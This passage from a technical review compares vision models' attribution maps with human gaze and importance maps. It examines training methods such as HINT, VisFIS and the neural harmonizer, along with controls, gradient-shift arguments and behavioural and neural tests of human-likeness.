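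The table gives each map's score as a percentage of the human ceiling. The last two columns use a partial correlation, which removes from both the model's score and the ceiling any agreement that a central map could explain. The outline of people comes from human annotations. Molmo and Qwen3.5 are much larger models that other teams trained.

| Map | Description | Social | Description, centre removed | Social, centre removed |
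|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 89% | 54% | 68% |
| ViT with LSTM | 83% | 81% | 63% | 66% |
| CNN with transformer | 60% | 74% | 48% | 54% |
| ViT with transformer | 47% | 57% | 36% | 52% |
| Average fixation map of the other images | 94% | 74% | −3% | −2% |
| Outline of people | 80% | 98% | 72% | 92% |
| Molmo 7B | 94% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 76% | 32% | 54% |

LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the ceiling and transformer decoders 47–74%. The choice of decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variation in agreement as the choice of encoder. However, the encoder mattered more when Christian and colleagues used the same maps to predict brain recordings. The transformer decoders were also larger and deeper than the LSTMs, so decoder type alone may not explain the result.

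A score of 89% is less close to human than it sounds, because the ceiling is only 0.25 for the description task and 0.27 for the social task. The ceiling is the average correlation between two individual viewers, and a good model can exceed it. Suppose two viewers' maps correlate at 0.25 because they share a pattern of attention, with independent noise added to each map. The shared pattern would correlate at √0.25 = 0.5 with each viewer's map, so a model that predicted it perfectly would score 200% of the ceiling.

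The best model's maps also distributed attention very differently from people's fixation maps. People concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26 patches, while both LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196. The small differences between patches still ranked them in roughly the same order as people's fixations did, partly because the models' ranking favoured the centre. In the description task, the average fixation map of the other images matched people's fixations better than all four trained models did, without using the photograph.

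The LSTM models also did not adjust to the task as people did. The human maps for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.66, compared with about 0.75 for the LSTM models and 0.35 for the transformer models. The LSTM models' maps therefore changed less between tasks than people's did, while the transformer models' maps changed more.

The CNN-LSTM model is about level with Molmo on the raw scores but well behind once the centre's influence is removed, at 54% against 89% for descriptions. Molmo's maps therefore contain much more information about where people look in a particular image. However, they come from a single attention head, which Christian and colleagues selected from 784 because it matched human fixations best. They checked the choice on images they had not used to make it, so the match is probably not a coincidence. One part of Molmo therefore follows the regions people look at, but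 the model's answer may depend mainly on other parts.

### Asking a model where people look

Researchers can also ask a VLM where people would look. This tests how well the model can predict human gaze, not which parts of the image it uses itself. A model could predict that people look at faces and still identify a street from its shop signs.

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to predict where people would look in 33 pictures of places such as streets and corridors. GPT-4o returned 20 to 25 weighted points per picture, which the researchers blurred into a map. They compared these maps with the gaze of ten students using Pearson correlation, which compares the maps' values instead of their ranks, and the average was 0.52. With the same prompt, Gemini Pro scored 0.57, Gemini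 Flash 0.51 and Claude 0.43.

The prompt gave the models part of the answer by telling them to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards and readable text, and to favour the centre slightly. The study has no centre baseline or human ceiling, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.52 came from the models looking at each picture. The maps are also not attributions, because the procedure doesn't measure which pixels affected an output.

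In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) used both approaches on Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4, with 4,887 photographs that people had viewed while searching for an object or memorising the scene. Zhang asked the models to point to the places they would examine for each task, and separately made maps from their attention weights. The table gives the Pearson correlations with human fixations for the same task.

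| Task | Qwen, points named | Qwen, attention weights | Gemma, points named | Gemma, attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Memorising (scenes without the object) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The models adapted their answers to the task. When the object was present, Qwen's search points correlated at 0.73 with the fixations of people searching, but only 0.15 with those of people memorising the scene. However, the models were prompted to point at the object if they could see it, so the high scores in the first row partly measure their ability to find it. Searches for absent objects are a harder test, because the model has to work out where a bottle would probably be. On these searches, a network trained on human fixations scored 0.54, moderately better than Qwen's 0.45.

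The attention weights matched people less well in every comparison, even though Zhang had chosen the layers that best matched human fixations on 54 pilot images. For the search task, the weights are taken as the model reads the object's name in the prompt, before it writes an answer. They are therefore evidence that the task affects how the model processes the image, but they don't identify what caused it to name a particular point.

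Qwen's written reasoning shows how a similar map can come from a different process. Qwen often concluded that the object was absent and only then listed places where one might expect it, whereas people look at likely places to find out whether the object is there. In search, the order of Qwen's points matched the order of human fixations hardly better than chance. Zhang cautions that similar behaviour does not imply the same mechanism.

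### How much depends on the attribution method

As with GLIMPSE, agreement with human maps can change greatly when only the attribution method changes. In the Clicktionary study, Linsley and colleagues applied three methods to one CNN, VGG16. The correlation with human maps was modest for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), at 0.33, and close to zero for a sensitivity map, at 0.03. Class activation mapping scored only 0.10 and 0.06 on two sets of images, even though they had selected the version of the network whose class activation maps best matched the human ones.

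Comparisons between architectures have the same problem. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared gaze with maps from the CNN ResNet-50, a ViT and Vision Mamba, a model that processes image patches in sequence while updating an internal state. They used a different attribution method for each model, so differences in the results may come from the methods rather than the models. The table gives Pearson correlations on test images.

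| Model and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| ViT, version of LRP | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba, version of LRP | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

On X-rays, changing the explanation method for ResNet-50 made a difference of 0.20, while switching from ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM to the ViT with its own method made a difference of 0.01.

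The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. Jensen-Shannon similarity treats each map as a probability distribution and measures how much the two distributions overlap, with 1 for identical maps. By this measure, Vision Mamba's maps matched gaze best on X-rays, at 0.82, even though their correlation with gaze was almost zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the maps highlight the right areas but with the wrong intensities.

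A nearly uniform map could produce the same pattern. For example, if the gaze shares for four patches are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and a model's map gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24, the Jensen-Shannon similarity is about 0.99 but the correlation is exactly 0. The model's map would overlap with the gaze map only because both are spread over the whole image, without identifying any region of interest.

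The correlation can also be high when people and the model use different features. On the face images, people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while the ResNet-50 maps highlighted the mouth and cheeks. The correlation was still about 0.7, probably because both maps had high scores on the face and low scores on the background. For recognising emotions, the difference between eyes and mouth is more interesting than this shared focus on the face.

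Gaze is also an imperfect record of the evidence people use. The X-ray gaze data come from one radiologist, who presumably also looked at healthy areas to rule out disease there. A faithful map of the evidence for pneumonia could leave those areas blank. People searching for a bottle likewise look around images that contain none. Models don't need to explore, because they receive the whole image at once. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may match gaze better simply because they cover these exploratory fixations. ClickMe and VQA-HAT are closer to the evidence people need, but their weakness is that participants choose the regions deliberately.

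Differences in test conditions can also make people and models appear to differ when they don't. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) re-examined a reported difference in object recognition and found that it disappeared when they tested people and models under more similar conditions.

An attribution map can become more like a map of where people look without the model becoming more human-like. FovEx, a method from *Human-inspired Explanations for Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2024), is an example. It imitates human vision, which is sharp only near the point a person is looking at. The method blurs the image except around one point, runs the classifier, and uses the gradient to move the point to where a sharper view would make the target class more likely.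 After several steps, it places a weighted round spot at each simulated fixation and adds up the spots to make the attribution map.

Panda and colleagues applied FovEx to an already trained ResNet-50 and ViT, and compared its maps with the gaze of people viewing photographs without a task. To score each map, they rescaled it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged its values at the points where people looked. FovEx scored about three times as high as Grad-CAM and 14% higher than RISE. Part of this advantage may come from the form of its maps, because FovEx builds them from round spots, as researchers do with human fixation maps.

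The maps that matched human gaze more closely were not consistently more faithful to the model. On the ViT, FovEx scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on insertion (0.840 against 0.818, where higher is better) but clearly worse on deletion (0.240 against 0.157, where lower is better).

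## Training models to match human importance maps

FovEx made attribution maps more human-like by changing the explanation method, not the model. Researchers can instead keep the method and train the model to produce more human-like maps, hoping it will rely on the same regions as people. But the model might learn to produce such maps without changing how it makes decisions.

### How an explanation loss works

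The general recipe adds two terms:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss penalises wrong answers, the explanation loss penalises differences between the two maps, and λ sets the balance between them. Training computes how the total loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. If the map is a gradient, it is a derivative of the class score S with respect to the pixels x, so computing how a weight w affects the map requires a second derivative, ∂²S/∂w∂x.

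A tiny network might compute the score S = v × max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₂ is a region that people did not mark. When w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, the gradient of S with respect to x₂ is vw₂. If v = 3 and w₂ = 2, this gradient is 6, and a squared penalty on it is (vw₂)² = 36. The derivative of the penalty is 2v²w₂ = 36 with respect to w₂ and 2vw₂² = 24 with respect to v. A training step on this penalty with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers w₂ to 1.64 and v to 2.76, which reduces the gradient for x₂ to about 4.5.

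The step also weakens the effect of x₁, because both inputs pass through v. The task loss has to counteract this. Without the task loss, the network could avoid the penalty by ignoring the image altogether.

In an early version of this approach, *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised squared gradients of the log-probabilities in regions marked as irrelevant. They did not require large gradients in relevant regions, since these are often small when a model is far from changing its answer. In one experiment, they added a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. When gradients in the square were penalised, test accuracy was about 96%, matching that of the same network on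 normal digits.

The network must have stopped relying on the squares, because their shade was misleading in the test. But Ross and colleagues knew the shortcut in advance and could mark exactly where it was. Human importance maps are much less specific, since they show where people find evidence.

### HINT and the random-region control

Models that answer questions about photographs often rely on the question alone. They may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of some bananas, even if the bananas are green. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which is meant to correct this using the VQA-HAT maps. These cover 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the training data.

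The model receives the image as boxes from an object detector. HINT scores each box by the average human importance inside it, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside. An average of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside gives 0.75. The network's own importance for a box, α, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features, added up over the features. The two scales are not comparable, so HINT compares only the rankings:

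explanation loss = Σ |αᵣ − αₛ|

where the sum runs over the pairs of boxes r and s that the network ranks in the opposite order to people. Suppose people score the bananas 0.8, the shelf 0.6 and a sign 0.3, while the network's values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The network wrongly ranks the bananas below the shelf, which adds 0.3, and below the sign, which adds 0.1. The shelf and the sign are in the right order and add nothing, so the loss is 0.4.

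Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. The most common answer to "What sport…" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that has memorised typical answers does badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP and from 62.85% to 63.38% on the standard VQAv2 dataset. The rank correlation between the model's importance maps and human maps on new images rose from −0.09 to 0.18.

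Most of the gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%. Accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points on open questions and fell slightly on questions about numbers. This is a first reason to doubt that the model uses the image better, because a model can improve a lot on yes/no questions just by losing a bias toward one of the two answers.

Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead of its gradients did not help on VQA-CP (39.37%). The layers after the attention step do not have to use what it selects. When Selvaraju and colleagues hid boxes one at a time, the drops in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

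In image captioning, object outlines served as a substitute for human importance maps. Tuning the model to match them had a small and inconsistent effect on caption quality, as measured by the CIDEr score. The score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a test with unusual combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard test. People still rated the tuned model as more reasonable.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) then checked whether the human maps caused the accuracy gain. They repeated the training with reversed maps, which gave high scores to the regions people had ignored, and with random scores. They did the same with SCR, a related method that penalises a model when unimportant regions affect the correct answer more than important ones. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP in per cent.

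| Regions rewarded in training | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Relevant to people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 |
| Irrelevant to people | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 |

The content of the maps made no measurable difference to test accuracy. HINT trained on human maps had the same outcome, right or wrong, as each of the other versions on around 90% of test questions. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss works as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the training data too closely. HINT lowered training accuracy by 10 to 13 points, so the model relied less on the answers that were common in the training data. This helps on VQA-CP, where those answers are misleading. On VQAv2, where they are still useful,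 accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with human maps when the researchers fine-tuned only on questions that had maps.

To test this explanation, they replaced the maps with a penalty for giving any answer a high score, including the correct one. This crude loss scored up to 48.9% on VQA-CP, as good as HINT.

HINT did have some effect on what the model used. Training on human maps brought the most influential region in line with people's choices more often than the other versions did, though this region was still among the three most relevant ones in only 30% of correct answers. Given the control, however, the gain on VQA-CP is not evidence that the model learned to look in the right place.

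*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that these experiments underestimate such methods. It points out that many training and test questions concern things the object detector has missed or misdescribed, so no choice of boxes could provide the answer. Matching objects by position also labels too many boxes as relevant, an average of 5.4 per question in one dataset, compared with 2.6 when the match also considers what the boxes contain. These problems could explain why good maps had little effect, but they do not make HINT's original result usable as evidence again.

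### Training the answers as well as the map

A later method, *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), does pass the random-region control. It combines a map-matching loss with three others. One trains the model to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions, another trains it to be maximally uncertain when it sees only the unimportant ones, and the third pushes the attributions of unimportant regions towards zero. The table gives accuracy on questions whose answers are distributed differently from those in training.

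| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random regions | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS significantly beat the best model trained without maps on all three datasets, while HINT's loss did not on any of them. When VisFIS was trained with random regions instead, it did worse than ordinary training, so the content of the maps mattered. Only the VQA-HAT maps come from people. In the other two datasets, the important regions are objects that the question is known to refer to.

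Better accuracy did not require closer map agreement. On CLEVR-XAI, the map-matching loss alone raised agreement from 28.8 with ordinary training to 37.2, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The full VisFIS method lowered agreement to 22.7 but was the most accurate. Two of its losses act directly on the model's answers when regions are missing, which probably changes what the model relies on more than correcting the map does.

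Ying and colleagues also compared map agreement with accuracy on individual questions. For maps that were faithful by deletion-type tests, the model was correct about 90% of the time when the map matched the important regions very closely and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them very poorly. For unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy. Training that improves agreement may therefore help only when the map reflects what the model uses.

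Work on images with expert masks, such as medical scans, has had similar results. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) trained networks to ignore features outside the region an expert had marked. This improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but the networks whose maps moved furthest towards the marked regions did not reliably generalise best.

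### The neural harmonizer

The neural harmonizer, the training method of Fel and colleagues, applies an explanation loss to image classifiers and uses a far larger set of human maps. Its loss is

λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σ θ²

where g is the model's gradient map and h is the human importance map. Cross-entropy is the usual task loss for classifiers, and the last term discourages large weights θ.

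Pᵢ is level i of an image pyramid, a stack of copies of the map, each blurrier and smaller than the one before. If a model's map peaks a few pixels away from the human one, it is wrong at the finest level but may match at a coarser one. Adding up the levels therefore gives the model partial credit for finding roughly the right area.

The standardisation z shifts and rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the human map of four patches is [5, 1, 1, 1] and the model's map is [0.05, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01]. Both become [1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58], so the difference in scale does not add to the loss. The positive part (⁺) then sets the negative values to zero, leaving [1.73, 0, 0, 0]. If the model's peak were on the third patch instead, its map would become [0, 0, 1.73, 0], and the distance between the two maps would be √(1.73² + 1.73²) ≈ 2.45. Because only above-average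 values remain, the model's ranking of regions that are below average in both maps does not affect the loss.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks on the whole of ImageNet and applied the map term only to images with a ClickMe map. For the ViT, agreement with people on other images rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling of 0.66, which is a rise in rank correlation from about 0.19 to 0.48. Its classification accuracy also rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but hardly any accuracy. Agreement also rose on the separate Clicktionary maps, so the improvement was not limited to the ClickMe game. Fel and colleagues also report that the networks' behaviour became more human-like.

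These results are much stronger than HINT's, and forgotten language habits can't easily explain the rise in accuracy on ordinary test images. But Fel and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained without a map loss, not with ones trained on shuffled or random maps. A loss that smooths gradients could improve accuracy by regularising the network, whatever the maps contain. The training schedule may also have contributed. Without the harmonizer, the same schedule reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet-50 and VGG16, but Fel and colleagues describe no such check for the ViT, which had the most striking result.

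### Fine-tuning on fixation maps

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 photographs from the SALICON dataset, which approximates eye fixations by recording mouse movements. The experiment's main strength is its shuffled control, a model trained the same way except that each photograph was paired with the fixation map of a different one. This model could learn general habits, such as favouring the centre, but not where people look in a particular picture.

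The map in this experiment is attention rollout, and training changed only the weights of the attention layers, about a third of the total. The tuned model matched fixations better than both the original and the control on all five similarity measures. It also moved towards three known tendencies in human gaze:

| Measure | Original | Shuffled control | Tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy (bits) | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |
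| Extra attention to people and animals | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Extra attention to small objects | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

Entropy measures how widely a map spreads attention. A uniform map of this size would have 15.61 bits, so the model's attention remained very diffuse. The tuning closed only about a tenth of the gap between the model and people. The preference for people and animals grew by 0.008, but half of this growth also appeared in the control. The change for small objects is also small, but it is more interesting because its direction reversed.

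Accuracy on ordinary, distorted and unusually posed images did not change, which Knights interprets as gaining human-like attention without losing accuracy. The training made this result likely, because a second loss penalised any difference between the tuned and original models' final class tokens. The classifier that uses this token was frozen, so the loss encouraged the model to keep the same outputs while its attention map changed. The model could do this by changing how much attention each patch receives and compensating through what the patch passes on. The result is therefore evidence that attention maps can become more human-like with little effect on the decision, not that the decision became more human-like.

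The same method failed on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM replaced rollout. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation with fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights suggests that retraining damages a CNN's features because the network has no separate attention mechanism to adjust. That explanation cannot hold for all map-matching in CNNs, since the harmonizer improved both accuracy and agreement in a ResNet-50. The loss was also meant to raise agreement, so the sharp drop in agreement suggests that the optimisation itself went wrong. Knights trained only the last block of the network and weighted the map term differently than for the ViT.

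Researchers now use gaze to train models that write answers. *ChartGaze* (2025) penalizes differences between a model's attention and people's gaze when both read charts. Supervising attention directly in this way did not reduce language bias in the HINT experiments, although the models in the two studies are very different. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) measures whether the points a model names in its reasoning lie near human fixations, and notes that this does not capture the model's internal attention.

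### Models that look at one place at a time

Another approach builds the restriction into the model. A glimpse-based model processes a small, sharp section of the image, selects the next location, and classifies the image after a few steps. The sequence of locations, or scanpath, is part of the computation, so the model cannot have used fine detail from areas it never sampled.

*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) trained such a model without gaze data, rewarding it when its final classification was correct. EVA adds a blurred view of the surroundings, a CNN to process the sharp section, and two control mechanisms. One makes the choice of location more random when prediction errors are changing, and the other regulates how much each glimpse affects the classification. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The gaze score combines several measures of similarity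 to human scanpaths and subtracts the score a model would get by always looking at the centre.

| Model | Accuracy | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|
| RAM, an early glimpse model | 62.3% | −0.041 |
| Saccader | 77.8% | −0.001 |
| EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| EVA with a pre-trained CNN | 76.1% | 0.080 |
| EVA without the gate | 79.0% | 0.026 |
| EVA with the CNN but no control mechanisms | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| EVA without the CNN | 62.4% | 0.057 |

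Pan and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", in which a stronger CNN makes the model more accurate but reduces its need to look around as people do. The CNN-only version fits this description, since it is more accurate than RAM or EVA without the CNN but has a poor gaze score. But the trade-off is not strict. The full EVA model beats Saccader on both measures, and removing the gate lowers accuracy by less than a point but cuts the gaze score by more than half. Using a pre-trained CNN lowers accuracy by 3.6 points and slightly improves the gaze score, but that version also has a different CNN, so the comparison doesn't isolate the trade-off.

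Even here, a human-like scanpath shows only where the model sampled, and the model may also use evidence from the blurred surroundings that the scanpath does not show.

### Can the map change while the decision stays the same?

For ordinary classifiers, a short argument shows that a gradient map can match people perfectly without any change in the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g of the image to every class score fᵢ. The softmax probabilities do not change, because the extra factor cancels:

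exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The gradient of each score, however, changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any function at all.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes boats from cars only by the amount of water, w, and ignores the hull, h. Adding g = 3h − 3w to both scores has this effect:

| | Original | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
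| Score for "boat" | 3w | 3h |
| Score for "car" | 0 | 3h − 3w |
| Difference, which sets the probabilities | 3w | 3w |
| Gradient map for "boat" (hull, water) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |

The new map for "boat" highlights only the hull, as a person would, so an explanation loss would fall to zero. But the classifier still relies entirely on the water and would make the same mistakes.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made this kind of change to a VGG19 network. The highlighted area in Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores before the softmax moved to the upper left corner of the picture, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

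The argument applies only to some explanation losses. It doesn't apply to the one used by Ross and colleagues, who penalised gradients of log-probabilities, because g cancels there. The harmonizer uses the gradient of the network's output, so the argument applies if that output is the score before the softmax. The argument doesn't apply directly to attention rollout, but compensation inside the attention layers would have a similar effect.

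Using probabilities does not solve the problem completely, because a gradient describes only the slope at one point. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise show that the gradients of two models' losses can differ considerably even when the losses are similar.

This doesn't show that training finds such a solution. A pure score shift would leave accuracy unchanged, so it cannot fully explain the harmonized ViT, whose accuracy rose. But a change in accuracy shows only that some decisions changed, not that the model now relies on the regions in its map. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest a less artificial way for a model's map to differ from what it relies on. In their account, gradient maps look sensible because the class scores also capture, as a side effect, what typical images of each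 class look like. When they trained a network to strengthen this side effect, its gradient maps improved while its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. An explanation loss might similarly teach a model what boats look like without making it use that knowledge to recognise them.

Better evidence would come from tests that do not use the map. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) runs a model on each question once with all the objects in the image, once with only the relevant ones and once with only the irrelevant ones. The model passes if its answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. If it still answers "red" when the red boat is missing, its answer did not depend on the boat. In the example with the hull and the water, adding g would not change the result, because the test depends only on the model's answers.

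A convincing experiment would apply this test to three copies of a model: one trained with human maps, one with shuffled maps and one without an explanation loss. The copy trained with human maps should depend more on the regions people marked than the other two do, and an attribution method not used in training should show the same difference. Knights included the copy trained with shuffled maps but held the outputs fixed. Fel and colleagues let the outputs change but compared their method only with ordinary training.

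Tests that hide image regions also predict performance on new kinds of images imperfectly. Ying and colleagues used such tests to predict accuracy on their shifted question sets. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with that accuracy, and adding the hiding tests gave 0.852. Researchers would therefore also need to change the shortcut itself and check whether the model still succeeds, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey squares.

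## Whether matched maps bring human-like behaviour and brain-like responses

A human-like attribution map doesn't prove that a network makes decisions as people do. Researchers have therefore also tested whether networks trained on human maps behave like people, and whether their internal activity resembles activity recorded in monkeys' brains.

### Measuring human-likeness without maps

Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether they succeed and fail on the same ones, beyond what chance would produce:

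κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each classify 80% of images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If the actual figure is 84%, then κ = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

Researchers measure shape bias with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual formula, the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. If a model sees 100 of these aeroplanes and answers "aeroplane" for 30, "elephant" for 10 and something else for 60, its shape bias is 0.75, although it recognised the shape in only 30 of them. Adults score about 0.96 and most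 networks between 0.2 and 0.4, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

The test pictures are also imperfect. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows that the texture sometimes contains outlines of the object it came from, so a model may use shape to give an answer that is counted as texture-based. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background and left it on the object. The scores changed, although this should make little difference to a pure measure of shape processing.

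Other tests compare how people and models judge similarity, cope with missing or altered pixels, or respond internally. To compare internal responses, researchers fit a regression that predicts a neuron's responses from the activity of a network's units, then test it on new images.

### Recognising partly revealed objects

Fel and colleagues trained networks with the neural harmonizer, which penalises differences between gradient maps and ClickMe maps, then tested how those networks used the regions people consider important. They showed 199 online participants 100 pictures of animals and 100 of other things. Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of the object's important pixels, as ranked by the Clicktionary maps, against a background of noise. The picture appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had another 150 milliseconds to press a button for "animal" or "not an animal".

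The networks saw the same pictures. A network's answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of its 1,000 classes was an animal. Fel and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of important pixels revealed. People make mistakes under time pressure, so the researchers rescaled the curves to compare how quickly accuracy rose rather than how high it got.

Among the ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have less human-like curves. BagNet33 matched people best, though its ImageNet accuracy was only 63.0%. The harmonized ViT was an exception to this trend. Its accuracy rose with the number of revealed pixels much as people's did, whereas an ordinary ViT needed more of the important pixels to reach the same relative accuracy.

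This is better evidence than a matching map, because the test depends only on the network's answers. The network was also not trained on partly revealed pictures or human decisions.

However, the test is closely related to the training, since a network that has learned to rely on the regions people mark should do well when only those regions are visible. The result therefore supports the claim that harmonizing changes which regions a network uses, but it is weaker evidence that the network processes them as people do. Classifying images only as animal or non-animal also hides most errors, such as mistaking a dog for a fox. There is also no control with shuffled maps, as with the accuracy gains.

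### Adversarial changes

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) measured how large the change had to be for 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and whether it fell on the regions marked in ClickMe maps.

More accurate networks needed larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and size of change), but the changes matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The correlation between attacks and human maps was −0.15 for the most accurate network (89.6% accuracy) and 0.38 for MixNet-L (79.0%).

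Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. In one picture, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest almost untouched. The harmonized ResNet-50 also tolerated fairly large changes, 14.69 on average, compared with 23.95 for a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. The harmonized network was 14% more accurate than that one.

The match between the attacks and human maps depends more on the training than it seems to. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful attack is a scaled copy of the gradient. If one class leads another by 2 points and the gradient of this lead for two pixels is (3, 4), the smallest change that removes the lead is (−0.24, −0.32), because 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. Real networks are not linear, but attacks on them also follow gradients, and the harmonizer trains gradients to match ClickMe maps. However,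 the attacks use log-probabilities, so an equal shift in all the class scores cannot explain the result.

The size of the change is more informative because the harmonizer does not train for it directly. But its training recipe also blends pairs of images and softens the labels, which alone might make a network more tolerant. As a control, Linsley and colleagues trained four architectures with this recipe but without human maps, though they did not include the ResNet-50.

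They argue that an attack on the features people use would lose its advantage, because people would notice it more easily and be affected by it too. That is plausible, but they did not show the altered pictures to people.

### Predicting neurons in monkeys

The inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, is important for recognising objects. For years, networks that classified images better were also better at predicting how its neurons respond. According to Linsley, Feng and Serre, this was true up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses. They found that networks with higher accuracy than this predicted the responses less well.

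Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested whether harmonizing could reverse the decline, using recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey looked at a fixed point while each of 14 photographs appeared at many positions, so the recordings show how strongly each part of a photograph drove the neurons. A regression predicted these responses from a network's features. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and recorded responses to a photograph left out of the fitting, divided by a noise ceiling.

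Six harmonized networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of 135 other networks in all three sets of recordings (t = 5.30, 6.11 and 6.89), but explained only 50–60% of the variation in those responses. The ordinary networks often responded to the background where the neurons responded to faces and objects. In one comparison, the features that best predicted the neurons' responses were mostly faces, arms and heads for a harmonized ResNet-50, but backgrounds and edges were prominent for an ordinary one.

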